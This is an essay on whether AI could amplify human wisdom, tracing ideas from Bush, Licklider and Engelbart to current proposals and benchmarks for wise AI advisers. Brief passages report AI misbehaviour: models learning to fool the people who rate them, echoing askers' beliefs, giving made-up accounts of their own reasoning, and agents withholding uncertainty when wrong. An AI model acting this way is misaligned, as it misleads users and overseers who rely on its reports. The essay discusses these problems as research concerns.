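# Could advanced AI amplify human wisdom and not only human power?

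## What would it mean for AI to amplify wisdom rather than power?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly aims to help people do more, such as find drugs, write software, move goods, and win wars. A smaller number of researchers study whether the same systems could help people better judge what to do. Their proposals include assistants that trace the consequences of a choice, software that lets large groups reason together, and programs that help people examine their own values. Power here means the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, whatever they are. Wisdom means skill in handling problems that no calculation can settle, including knowing the limits of one's knowledge and weighing which ends are worth pursuing.

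A health minister might be in the second week of an epidemic, facing a disease that no doctor in her country has seen before. AI that added to her power might design a candidate vaccine in days, send ventilators to the right hospitals, or find every contact of a patient from phone records. These abilities would make her decisions more effective, whether good or bad, but they wouldn't make it easier to decide whether to close the schools. More wisdom would help her with that decision, though she could still choose wrongly. She might notice that the death rate she was given covers only hospital patients, and so leaves out everyone with a mild illness. She might ask what a closure does to children who get their one hot meal at school, call the regional doctor whose figures don't fit the national model, and write down in advance what evidence would make her reopen.

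Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American states competed with one another and with the federal government for masks and ventilators, as Sternberg and Glück recall in *Wisdom*, their book on the psychology of wisdom. This was an example of power without wisdom. A cleverer purchasing system in every state would have intensified the competition without producing any more masks.

The question comes from a claim that humanity's understanding lags behind its technological power. Glück and Weststrate (2022) make a version of this claim in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*: societies are more intelligent and better educated than ever, yet they face an unprecedented array of social and environmental problems, many of their own making. Cotton-Barratt extends the worry to AI in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, which announced a prize contest run with the research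 group AI Impacts. He expects AI to create many high-stakes decisions so novel that experience will offer little guidance.

### Problems that no calculation settles

The definition of wisdom above follows *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Johnson, Karimi and nine other psychologists and computer scientists, including the wisdom researcher Igor Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The article defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, those that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation.

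In the article's preprint, Johnson and colleagues define seven ways a problem can be intractable, and the minister can face all seven in one week.

| Kind of problem | What blocks the calculation | In the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | Conflicting values share no common scale | Deaths among the old against a lost year of school |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what the decider wants | After a year of phone tracking, people may accept surveillance they now reject |
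| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them non-arbitrary probabilities | What the virus will do to survivors in twenty years |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | Whether one infected traveller goes to one crowded wedding |
| Non-stationary | The underlying process changes over time | The virus mutates and people change their habits |
| Out-of-distribution | The situation lies far beyond experience or data | The ministry's plans all assume influenza |
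| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take infeasible computing resources | The ideal order in which to vaccinate every household |

Johnson and colleagues sort these problems by what goes wrong. In the first two the goals are ambiguous, in the next four nobody can attach probabilities to outcomes, and in the last the computing resources run out. More powerful AI helps with some of these more than others. Faster machines directly reduce the last kind of problem, and better data helps with parts of the middle group. Neither can resolve ambiguous goals, such as how many school days the minister should trade for a life.

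Johnson and colleagues divide the strategies people use to cope with such problems into object-level strategies, which address the problem itself, and strategies for managing one's own thinking. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers. Many of them are heuristics, rules of thumb that use a few pieces of information and ignore the rest, such as "avoid the worst case". Others are narratives, where someone builds a causal story from past cases and uses it to predict what will happen, or formal procedures, such as a doctor's risk score. However, people have too many of these strategies. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice, but they would lead a minister deciding on a lockdown to opposite choices.

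Metacognition is the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. In this account it has three functions: finding the inputs a strategy needs, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result makes sense before acting on it. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a puzzling patient. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms (intellectual humility) and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking). She considers whether this patient is unusual enough to limit what the colleague's expertise can offer (context adaptability), and in the end adopts the colleague's view (epistemic deference). The other two skills on their list are imagining the different ways a situation could unfold, and recognising and integrating the interests of people who want different things.

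Much metacognition has little to do with wisdom. Someone who rechecks a sum is monitoring their own thinking, but the sum has a right answer. Johnson and colleagues use the term "perspectival metacognition" only for the kind that coordinates several viewpoints, often ones that no common standard can rank. They also say that most people have these skills to some degree, and that nearly everyone is wise on some occasions and foolish on others. If that is right, ordinary users already have some of the skills that an AI tool would need to amplify.

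### Does wisdom have to be good?

In *Wisdom*, the psychologists Baltes and Staudinger (2000) set out a different account, the Berlin model, which treats wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. Researchers give participants a life problem, such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to leave home at once, and ask them to think aloud. Trained raters then score the answers on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to handle it, awareness of a life's contexts and stages, tolerance for differences in values, and the recognition and management of uncertainty. The first two reward knowledge, which today's AI systems have a lot of. Johnson and colleagues focus mainly on the ability to steer one's own thinking, where they think those systems are weakest, so a machine could look much wiser on the Berlin criteria than on theirs.

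Sternberg's balance theory makes moral purpose part of the definition of wisdom. Wise people apply their knowledge and skills towards a common good, guided by positive ethical values. They balance their own interests against those of others and of larger groups, over the short and the long term. In *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, Sternberg says failed leaders lacked wisdom, not conventional intelligence, and lists unrealistic optimism and a false sense of knowing everything among the symptoms.

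Johnson and colleagues give the example of Ron, a political consultant who wants his candidate to win. He imagines that the candidate has already lost, asks what caused the loss, and plans accordingly. They count this as wisdom. Sternberg and Glück, however, hold that nobody can be wise without positive ethical values, and they advise judging whether a leader is wise by whom the leader is trying to benefit. By that test, nobody can say whether Ron is wise without knowing what the candidate will do in office. If the candidate is a would-be tyrant, Ron has only the skill that Aristotle called cleverness and distinguished from practical wisdom.

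Baltes and Staudinger take a middle position. Their criteria include tolerance of other people's values, which they say does not mean full relativism, and an explicit concern with virtue and the common good. Johnson and colleagues concede that most models of wisdom make concern for others central and that there is more to wisdom than metacognition. They suggest that metacognition and concern for others may go together because looking after the common good may be the best policy, even for selfish people, when they deal with the same partners repeatedly or care about their reputation. They also report that people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good, and say that perhaps wise AI would be too. But the selfish reason to look after the common good seems to weaken as power grows, because a ruler or company that no longer needs partners has less to lose from a bad reputation.

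At a meeting in Toronto in July 2019, described by Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, wisdom scientists agreed on a common model in which wisdom is the "morally-grounded" use of metacognition. In *The Science of Wisdom*, Grossmann explains the moral part as a set of aspirations, including balancing one's own interests with those of others and pursuing truth. These aspirations rule out the liar and the pure egoist, but they do not settle which of two honest, public-spirited ministers is right about closing schools. Sternberg's stricter wording does not settle it either, since Sternberg and Glück themselves note how easily people mistake the good of their own tribe for the good of everyone. It seems more useful to count the weighing of ends as part of wisdom without specifying the correct ends in the definition, though someone could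 then be skilled at most of what the definition covers and still do harm.

The disagreement extends to measurement. Glück and Weststrate report that correlations between different measures of wisdom tend to be no larger than .30, so a person who scores high on one may well score low on another. Different studies have found that wisdom is unrelated to age, rises with it, falls with it, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. An experiment in which AI "makes people wiser" has therefore shown a gain on one measure, and another measure could well give a different result.

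Results are not a reliable measure of wisdom either. Sternberg and Glück argue that countries controlled the coronavirus best where leaders acted wisely, but they observe that the best-prepared countries were those that SARS had hit in 2002–2003, so preparation may also explain the difference. Glück and Weststrate propose judging conduct instead, so that behaviour with the marks of wisdom counts as wise even if it turns out badly, because some situations have no good solution.

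### Wise machines, wiser users, wiser institutions

Discussions of AI and wisdom often treat three different things as one. Wise AI is an AI system that itself reasons wisely. A wisdom tool is an AI system meant to improve its users' judgement, foresight or moral reflection. AI can also make an institution, such as a ministry or a court, wiser by changing what it notices and how it corrects its mistakes. Any of these can happen without the other two.

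Suppose a health ministry buys an AI adviser that reports its uncertainty, looks for dissenting views and weighs interests fairly. The minister signs whatever it recommends, and her decisions improve for as long as the system works. After five years, however, she is no better at judging an epidemic herself, and the officials who used to argue with her have left, so nobody at the ministry would notice if the system went wrong. The AI is wise, but it has not amplified human wisdom. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether people might hand over the work of metacognition and lose the skill, or whether the machine might serve as a prosthesis that makes them wiser in practice.

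A program could help a minister become wiser without being wise itself. Before she signs an order, the program prompts her to imagine that a year has passed and the order has failed, and to write down why. It also logs her predictions and later shows her how many came true. A programmer could write this software in an afternoon, but the minister may well become a better judge and take the habit with her to her next post. Her ministry may still learn nothing, because a government can fail to act on what some of its members foresee. In September 2019, according to Sternberg and Glück, White House economists published a study of the damage that a pandemic would do to the United States, and the government did not act on it.

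In the third case, software would collect figures from every clinic and put those that fit the national model worst at the top of the weekly meeting's agenda. It would only sort numbers, and people at the meeting would reason as they always did, but the ministry would find its errors weeks earlier. Grossmann (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom*, reports that some researchers now ask whether wisdom belongs to a whole social system and its surroundings more than to a person. If it does, the ministry could be called wiser in a literal sense.

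These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. An AI system's high score on a test of wise reasoning is very little evidence that its users reason wisely, and a trial in which users improve is little evidence that the cabinet they report to will. The dangers also differ. Cotton-Barratt separates unwise actions by humans, which trusted advice might prevent, from unwise actions by AI systems that people have put in charge of something. His description of a smart but unwise plan applies to both. Each step follows cleverly from the one before, but the planner loses sight of the original goal along the way.

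### How AI systems learn, and which abilities come first

Most current proposals rest on language models, the AI systems that produce text and form the basis of today's AI assistants. Given a user's request, a language model computes which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. To train the model, the developer first runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its billions of internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. The resulting model continues any text fluently but has no special tendency to be helpful. People then rate or compare the model's answers, a separate program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers it predicts people would rate highly. Developers now commonly add practice on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

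Wisdom is hard to train with typical methods, which score a system's output. Johnson and colleagues point out that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A system could learn to copy a wise person's decisions without doing any of the thinking that led to them. Practice on checkable tasks avoids relying on a judge's taste, but only because those tasks have known answers, and the minister's problem does not. This is one reason to suspect that ordinary commercial development will improve cleverness faster than wisdom.

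People who share the suspicion often appeal to differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government afraid of engineered viruses might fund faster vaccines and better air filters now, and withhold money from research that makes viruses more contagious. The aim is for the protection to arrive first, which doesn't require stopping anything altogether. Cotton-Barratt thinks the automation of wisdom could be a crucial target for this approach, because he worries that machines could automate smart actions well before they can automate wise ones.

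He takes seriously the objection that this is just more work on AI capabilities. He answers "Maybe!" and accepts that good performance probably needs systems with more advanced general abilities than those of 2024, when he was writing. But he thinks that at any given level of general ability, a system's wisdom could keep up or fall behind. Prioritising wisdom makes sense only if it can fall behind, because then funders and developers have some influence over which comes first. Even then, calling a wisdom tool "protective" assumes something about who will use it, since the program that makes the minister imagine her order failing would work just as well for someone planning to spread the virus.

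## Did earlier computers make people wiser, as promised?

Researchers made similar promises for computers long before language models existed. Three American texts, from 1945, 1960 and 1962, set out most of them. Engineers have since built much of the equipment that the texts describe, so we can compare the promises with what happened.

Vannevar Bush coordinated the work of some six thousand American scientists during the Second World War. As the war ended, *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945) urged them to build machines that would help people use what humanity already knew. Researchers were publishing far more than anyone could read. Bush noted that Mendel's laws of genetics had been lost for a generation because the paper did not reach the few people able to build on it. He proposed the memex, a desk that would hold a private library on microfilm. Its owner could put two documents side by side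 and link them with a keystroke, then later call up either one from the other. A series of these links made a trail. Bush imagined a man studying why the short Turkish bow beat the English longbow in the Crusades. The man links an encyclopedia to a history, branches off into tables on elasticity, adds his own notes, and years later copies the whole trail for a friend.

A trail would preserve both a conclusion and how someone reached it. Bush wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute", but he hoped that people with better access to the record might "grow in the wisdom of race experience", meaning the experience of the human race. He feared that they might perish in conflict first.

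J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who moved into computing, tracked what he did during the hours he regarded as work in 1957. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six experiments to a common scale, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose problems by whether the clerical work was feasible. Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate.

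He proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, choose criteria and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. He also wanted computers to help people formulate problems by finding flaws in their reasoning as they worked. Helping people reason better is closer to wisdom than saving them time. The time saved improves judgement only if people use it to think about the results, and someone who no longer has to plot graphs by hand may use it to produce more graphs instead.

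### Engelbart's system of people and tools

The most detailed plan came from Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he aimed to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems, including those of diplomats, executives and social scientists. He believed the complexity of humanity's problems was growing faster than its population or output.

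Engelbart's explanation starts from a limit of the mind, which is that it works in small steps. People still solve large problems because their culture gives them ways to arrange those steps. He sorted these ways into four kinds. Artefacts are physical objects, including those used to handle symbols, such as a chart of cases on a health minister's wall. Language covers the concepts people use to divide up the world, such as the difference between deaths per patient and deaths per infection. Methodology means procedures, such as writing down in advance what evidence would justify reopening the schools. Training gives people enough skill to use the other three effectively.

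Engelbart treated the trained person and all these aids as a single system. A minister who lacks the concept of deaths per infection gets little from the chart, and even one who understands it needs someone to collect the figures. Engelbart therefore wanted to design the parts together, and expected an improvement in one to make improvements in the others possible. For example, if a computer makes a plan easy to rearrange, recording which claim each part of the plan rests on becomes worthwhile.

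He illustrated group work with an invented conversation. Several people sit at their own screens and work on one shared structure of arguments. Anyone who disagrees attaches an objection to the exact point in dispute and tags it as something the group must eventually resolve. No one can dominate, because people seldom have to stop and listen. One character estimates that three people working this way are perhaps ten times as effective as three without computers, and says that newcomers achieved a lot after fifteen hours of training. These numbers are part of the fiction, not trial results.

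The other half of the plan was to improve the process of improvement. Engelbart recommended that a group of four to six researchers begin by building tools for computer programmers, since the researchers were programmers themselves. They would make a simple tool for handling text and plans, use it in their own work, and then build the next tool faster, a process his laboratory came to call bootstrapping. Later a separate team would adapt the results for other professions.

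Programming also appealed to researchers because they could measure progress in it more easily than in most complex work, since a program either runs or fails. Engelbart had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he thought real gains would be obvious, and that researchers should make the work more scientific only if none had appeared after a year or so. This approach was sensible for programming but offered much less to diplomats, because a treaty has no such test. There is also no particular reason to expect a loop driven by gains in programming to improve diplomacy.

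### The laboratory's success and collapse

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart's group demonstrated its oN-Line System (NLS) at a computer conference in San Francisco. The presenters wrote and edited text, ran programs and organised work on a screen, using a keyboard, a one-handed five-key device and a new pointing device called the mouse. Irby, who later worked for Engelbart, recalls in *Doug Engelbart Introduction* that he went in not knowing what to expect and was "completely blown away". The 90-minute demonstration could show that the system worked, but not whether its users made better decisions.

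In 1969, Engelbart's student David Evans complained that NLS was a "highly developed monologue support system", according to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002). The group then added the Journal, a permanent archive in which members could file documents and link them to earlier ones. It gathered more than 30,000 entries in five years. Bardini and Friedewald consider it a powerful way to share information quickly and discuss half-formed ideas, but they are less sure that it ever served the planning its designers intended it for.

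Meanwhile, Bill English, Jeff Rulifson and other veterans left the laboratory in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In 1972 Engelbart divided his remaining staff into four groups and required them to meet for at least two hours a week, partly to develop the organisation. Members complained in the meetings about unclear roles and goals, and about Engelbart's habit of going off alone and returning with surprises. An outside consultant found a largely unacknowledged clash of values. Some staff then turned to a commercial self-improvement seminar, though the account of what followed rests partly on a fictionalised memoir.

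Engelbart had also volunteered to run the information centre for ARPANET, the computer network that the Pentagon's research agency ARPA was building. He hoped its users would adopt NLS, but most of them wanted a library, and simpler electronic mail programs spread instead of his. In October 1973 Richard Watson, a senior staff member, explained in a memo filed in the Journal that the laboratory kept interpreting network users' needs in terms of what NLS could do, and that it was trying to run a research project and a dependable service on the same system. ARPA stopped its funding the next year, and SRI sold the project in 1977. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart* blames the rise of the personal computer and unfavourable peer review, and dates the final loss of SRI's funding to 1979, which is hard to reconcile with the 1977 sale.

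One laboratory with a difficult sponsor and a dominant leader is a weak test of a general idea. Even so, its members had the best tools in the world for recording disagreements and diagnosed their own problem accurately, but they could not fix it because they could not agree to act on it.

### What spread and what did not

Many of the laboratory's inventions succeeded elsewhere. The Online Archive of California credits the laboratory with the mouse, a full windowing environment and online help, and traces its influence through Xerox PARC to Apple. Hypertext, text with links to other text, eventually reached almost everyone through the web. The designers at PARC put ease of use first, keeping the mouse and the ordinary keyboard but dropping the one-handed keys, which took practice.

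In Engelbart's terms, people adopted the artefacts but mostly not the language, methodology and training. One person can find a mouse useful within minutes, but a shared method for recording disputes helps only after several people have learned it, and any one of them can spoil it by going back to writing memos. Engelbart had foreseen that getting people to accept the new techniques might become the most critical problem. The Doug Engelbart Institute says that outside organisations used his tools over ARPANET from 1974 into the late 1980s, so the method found some willing users, but it never became an ordinary way to work.

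Bush's trails fared no better than Engelbart's methods. The Morning Paper's *As we may think* (2018) remarks that people now have plenty of documents and links and asks where the trails are. A link leads to another page but usually doesn't record why someone went there or what they concluded.

### Later attempts

Expert systems, which AI researchers developed from the 1970s, stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, one of the best known, was a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Yu and colleagues (1979) had outside specialists rate treatment plans without knowing who or what had produced them. The specialists rated MYCIN's plans at least as highly as those of Stanford faculty, but hospitals never adopted the program for routine care. The Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, for years to check that customers' computer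 orders included all the right parts. That task had correct answers, and the company could measure how much money XCON saved. Neither program was mainly meant to improve its users' own judgement.

Group decision support systems, which spread in the 1980s, came closer to the team Engelbart had imagined. People sat at networked terminals and typed ideas at the same time, often anonymously, then sorted and ranked them. Nobody had to wait for a turn or confront the boss. *Electronic Brainstorming and Group Size* (Gallupe et al., 1992) found that larger groups produced more ideas by typing than by talking. But a minister with a hundred suggestions for controlling an epidemic still has to choose among them, and the number of ideas a group produces is little evidence of how well it chooses.

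In argument mapping, people diagram a debate by connecting each claim to the reasons for and against it. Around 1970, the design theorist Horst Rittel helped develop an early form for what he called wicked problems, which have no final formulation and no test that shows when they are solved. They closely resemble the problems that call for wisdom. Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, reported that students who practised with mapping software for a semester made large gains on a standard test of critical thinking. The study did not compare randomly assigned groups, and the test had right answers, unlike a decision about closing schools. It is still the most encouraging result among these attempts. The course combined software with a method and months of training, much as Engelbart had recommended.

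The web gave billions of people access to Bush's record with almost no training. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) examined 496 articles on how digital media use relates to politics. The articles appeared between 2001 and 2021 and covered ten political variables, according to the Hertie School's *Are digital media bad for democracy*. People who used digital media more tended to participate more in politics and consume more information, a pattern researchers often saw in autocracies and new democracies. Greater use was also associated with lower political trust, more populism and growing polarisation, and these harmful associations appeared mainly in established democracies.

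Many of these findings are correlations, and people who already distrust politicians may simply spend more time online. In the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism*, Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the reviewers, makes the stronger claim that social media use causes more polarisation and less trust in the United States and Europe, though he adds that more research is needed. None of the variables measures wisdom, since distrust is reasonable when a government lies, and someone can take part in politics foolishly. But the review does undermine the hope that access to more information would be enough to make people wiser.

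### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the ambition could go wrong even if the machines worked. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was alarmed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that judgement draws on having lived a human life among other people, so nobody should hand certain decisions, such as a judge's, to a computer, however well it might perform. He also argued that computers had helped large institutions carry on as before, when the growing complexity of their work might otherwise have forced them to reform.

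The best reply is that excluding calculation also harms people. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' forecasts about patients, students and prisoners with those of simple formulas, and the formulas nearly always did as well or better. A parole board that ignores such formulas will keep some people in prison who would have done no harm. On this view, computers should make the predictions while people decide what to aim for, which is roughly the division of labour Licklider proposed.

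This seems right, though Meehl's comparisons cover only questions whose answers later become known. The division may also be less stable than it looks. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected machines eventually to outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. The reply also doesn't address Weizenbaum's point about institutions. A ministry with excellent forecasts can still spend years putting off the reforms that would have let it hear from its regional doctors.

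### Which causes could recur with AI

The amount of training people need to use a computer has changed the most. Licklider thought the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to the partnership he imagined between people and computers, but language models accept ordinary sentences. An assistant could also supply some of the method, for instance by asking the minister for the strongest case against her order just before she signs it. But learning to operate a tool is different from learning to think with it. The students who mapped arguments improved through months of practice, and students may lose that practice if an assistant draws the maps for them.

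Market demand could help or hinder the development of wisdom tools. Bush observed that manufacturers mass-produced adding machines because businesses wanted them, while machines for advanced analysis had too few buyers. AI assistants already have a mass market, so a wisdom tool can run on systems that other customers have paid for, and its makers need not depend on one military sponsor. But it is unclear whether enough people will pay for an assistant that slows them down by raising doubts, and today's commercial incentives may well favour one that doesn't.

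The lack of good measures seems the problem most likely to recur. Like Engelbart, AI developers have favoured programming partly because its results are easy to check, and wisdom still has no agreed test. Researchers now have one advantage over Engelbart, who had a single laboratory of custom-built equipment. They can give the same assistant to thousands of people, withhold it from thousands more, and compare the two groups' decisions.

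## Can a machine be made wise?

A trial like that needs an assistant to test, and some researchers think the assistant should be wise. Johnson and colleagues make one detailed proposal in an opinion article on wise machines, which reports no experiments of its own. *Coding wisdom*, a Warwick Business School news release about the work, calls it the first to propose realistic ways of building wisdom into AI, though an essay competition had already collected several proposals in 2024.

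### What today's systems lack

Johnson and colleagues say that language models have some rudimentary metacognition. Models can sort mathematics problems by the method that solves them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step led in the right direction. But they often invent an answer when the right response is "I don't know", and they are poor at judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. A model advising the health minister might give her an invented death rate in the same tone as a real one. Johnson and colleagues think the weakest point is perspectival metacognition, which coordinates several viewpoints, and they expect four benefits from improving it.

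A system that monitored its own reasoning could be more robust. It could detect that it had given opposite advice to two similar towns, look for what was missing from its data, and lower its confidence when a virus behaved unlike any it was trained on.

Explainability should improve too, because people explain their decisions by reporting on their own thinking. This works only if the reports are accurate, and Johnson and colleagues cite recent findings that models often make up an account of their reasoning that doesn't match how they reached the answer. People may do the same. On one view of the mind, people have no hidden reasons to look up, and they infer afterwards what must have motivated them. If so, a machine could offer only a useful story about its reasoning, though a stated reason can still constrain what someone does next.

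The third benefit is cooperation. Partners need to understand each other, filter out misleading information and make promises others can rely on. People back their promises with reputation, shame and guilt. Better metacognition might help a machine recognise what its human partners can and can't do, but it wouldn't give the machine anything to lose by breaking a promise.

The most ambitious claim is about safety. Developers usually try to align AI, which means making it pursue the goals its users intend. Johnson and colleagues point out that people disagree about goals, and that building in today's values could stall moral progress. They would instead align AI with good ways of reasoning, and rely on institutions such as governments and markets to reconcile competing interests. One such way of reasoning is a bias towards inaction whenever an action risks what some group would consider harm.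 But the epidemic shows how hard it is to keep values out of such a rule. Closing the schools and leaving them open both risk serious harm, so a programmer has to make a value judgment to decide which of the two counts as inaction.

### Training and architecture

Johnson and colleagues suspect that evolution built metacognition into the human brain, while people learn most rules of thumb from experience. If machines are similar, more training that rewards only answers may not be enough for them to develop metacognition. They suggest first training a model to recognise when a situation calls for, say, intellectual humility, and then training it to act humbly. They also suggest asking a model for both a strategy and an answer, and rewarding it only when the combination is right. Under either method, someone still has to decide which strategy was right, and a model could learn to state the approved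 strategy just as it learns to give the approved answer.

Perhaps no amount of training would make a machine wise without changes to its design. Johnson and colleagues list some more speculative changes of this kind. A system could pause at set points and seek outside verification whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. It could keep a reliability score for each source and lower the score when the source led to errors. A controller could choose between strategies while a separate auditor checked the results for contradictions, and the system could describe this process to the user. Several independently trained systems could question each other before giving an answer. A system could also use idle time to replay old decisions and correct its confidence.

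### Four ways to train a wise adviser

The competition that Cotton-Barratt announced drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a judge who runs the AI company Elicit, wanted essays that advanced the concepts, reasoned soundly and connected to experiments or working systems. He thought the essays met an average of 1 to 1.5 of these three criteria.

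Chris Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four ways to train AI advisors to be wise, though Leong calls the ratings "hot-takes". His main worry is that a model trained hard to earn high marks for wisdom would learn to fool whoever gives the marks.

Leong prefers imitation learning. A developer would choose several people regarded as wise and train a separate model to answer as each of them would. A minister could then put her question to a simulated epidemiologist, a simulated head teacher and a simulated philosopher, and let them argue. Leong thinks this target is easier to check than wisdom itself, because the developer can ask the real person whether they would say what the model said. For someone who has died, the developer can leave some of their writings out of the training and test whether the model predicts them. Users might also trust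 the advisers less blindly after watching them disagree. The method depends on finding wise people who agree to take part and produce enough material, and the dead can't answer new questions. Someone also has to decide who is wise. Leong replies that every method involves such a choice and that this one at least makes it visible.

In the standard, direct approach, people write examples of wise answers and rate the model's attempts. This is easy to carry out, but wisdom is unusually hard to rate. People disagree about it, and it may take years and many different situations to show whether advice is good. The wording of a question often reveals what the asker already believes, so the model can learn to repeat those beliefs. Averaging many people's ratings may also produce advice that no single wise person would give. Leong's example is a blend of Warren Buffett's advice on getting rich and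 the Dalai Lama's on spiritual growth, which could be foolish even if each man is wise on his own path.

In the principled approach, researchers would first work out the principles of wisdom and then build a system that follows them. Leong expects they would never finish, even with fifty years, and that each new theory would expose large blind spots in the one before. People would still have to rate how well the system followed the principles, which brings back the risk that it would fool them.

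The scattergun approach gives a model a fixed stock of wise sayings and trains it to pick the ones most relevant to the user's problem. A model that can't compose its own text is less able to manipulate people. It also can't help much, because relevant sayings can conflict, and a minister who receives both "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" still doesn't know whether to act.

Chi Nguyen, another judge, found the survey useful but wasn't persuaded that imitation was the best approach. Leong has also become less committed to it. After leading a project on wise advisers at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, he wrote that many approaches looked reasonable and that it would be arrogant to settle on one without much more investigation. He now also wants people to build prototypes alongside the theory, because an idea that looks good in theory can fail because of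 practical problems.

### Wisdom as distilled experience

Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000 for essays built on a distinction from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post about machine learning. Given a problem x, a direct optimiser searches through possible actions a and picks the one with the highest estimated reward r(a, x). An amortised optimiser returns g(x), where g is a function already fitted to many problems and their solutions. Most of the computation happens in advance, so each new answer takes little computation. A chess player who calculates six moves ahead is optimising directly, while one who sees at a glance that a position is lost is drawing on thousands of earlier games.

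According to AI Impacts' summary of his essays, Laine argues that much of what people call wisdom comes from amortised optimisation. Traditions, proverbs and an old doctor's hunches store the results of trial and error that nobody now has to repeat. This also helps explain why people associate wisdom with large decisions. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion versions, so a planner must use experience to discard nearly all of them without examining them.

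David Manley, a philosopher who judged the essays, objected that stored experience can just as easily be foolish. An arrow-maker who follows an old method because generations have refined it is being wise, but the same kind of process can lead someone to copy a harmful custom just because it is old. Many ideas survive only because they spread easily. Manley thinks wisdom lies in knowing when to trust what has been handed down, which takes deliberate reasoning that other people can inspect. This is close to what Johnson and colleagues call metacognition. Laine concedes that amortised optimisation is not sufficient for wisdom, and he expects it to matter less as AI speeds up change. A ministry whose plans all assume influenza, for example, may have plenty of experience and still be unprepared for a different disease.

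When Laine wrote, most language models began their answers immediately. Developers have since released reasoning models, which first write out long working in which they can try and reject different approaches. These models do far more direct optimisation than their predecessors, though the trained network still produces each step. This partly answers the worry about architecture, because a model that writes down its working can read it back and revise it. It also makes it less plausible that distilling so much human writing will make language models wise by default. But it does little to separate wisdom from experience, because a search needs some way to score the candidates, and no formula scores lost schooling against lost lives.

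### Tests of wise reasoning

Calibration is the easiest part of metacognition to test. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims given a 70 per cent chance turn out to be true. Johnson and colleagues want broader tests, starting from those that psychologists use on people. A model would read a detailed social dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and raters would score its reasoning against criteria set in advance. The dilemmas would have to be new, since models have read the published ones, and some should be problems an AI system could face itself, such as an ethically debatable request. Even so, they think only real-world experience can settle whether a system is wise, so they want it to be introduced slowly.

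Tests of human wisdom don't always work well on AI models. The benchmark in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the Self-Reflection and Insight Scale, a questionnaire designed for people to fill in about themselves. A model can give a reflective person's answers without doing any reflecting, so it seems better to observe how the model behaves.

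*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle evidence that contradicts what the model already believed, or two sources that contradict each other. Agents are language models that use tools such as web search over many steps. In the simpler tests, an agent received a question with two conflicting passages and, in a control run, the same question with two passages that agreed. In the harder tests, it had to research a question that the underlying model had earlier answered confidently but wrongly.

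The team used GPT-5 to score three behaviours. "Identify" measures whether the agent recognised the conflict while working, with penalties for both misses and false alarms. "Solve" is the share of recognised conflicts after which the agent tried something new and then finished properly. "Escalate" is the share of wrong final answers in which the agent told the user it was unsure.

Accuracy fell sharply when passages conflicted. An agent running GPT-5 answered 58 per cent of the simple questions correctly when the passages agreed, but only 3 per cent when they didn't. On a set of difficult web searches, Claude Code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 per cent on Identify, but when it was wrong, it often didn't mention any remaining doubt. Across all the agents and tests, agents admitted uncertainty less often where their accuracy was higher. In Sun and colleagues' fitted curve,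 Escalate fell from about 38 per cent at the lowest accuracy to under 10 per cent at the highest. They suggest that ordinary scoring may be responsible, because it sometimes rewards a guess but never rewards "I don't know".

They then added a short instruction telling each agent to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one set of research questions, GPT-5's Escalate score rose from 1.6 to 60.7 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. If we treat the accuracy score as the share of right answers, wrong answers with no warning fell from about 69 in every hundred answers to about 30. A minister might well prefer the agent with the added instruction, despite its lower accuracy.

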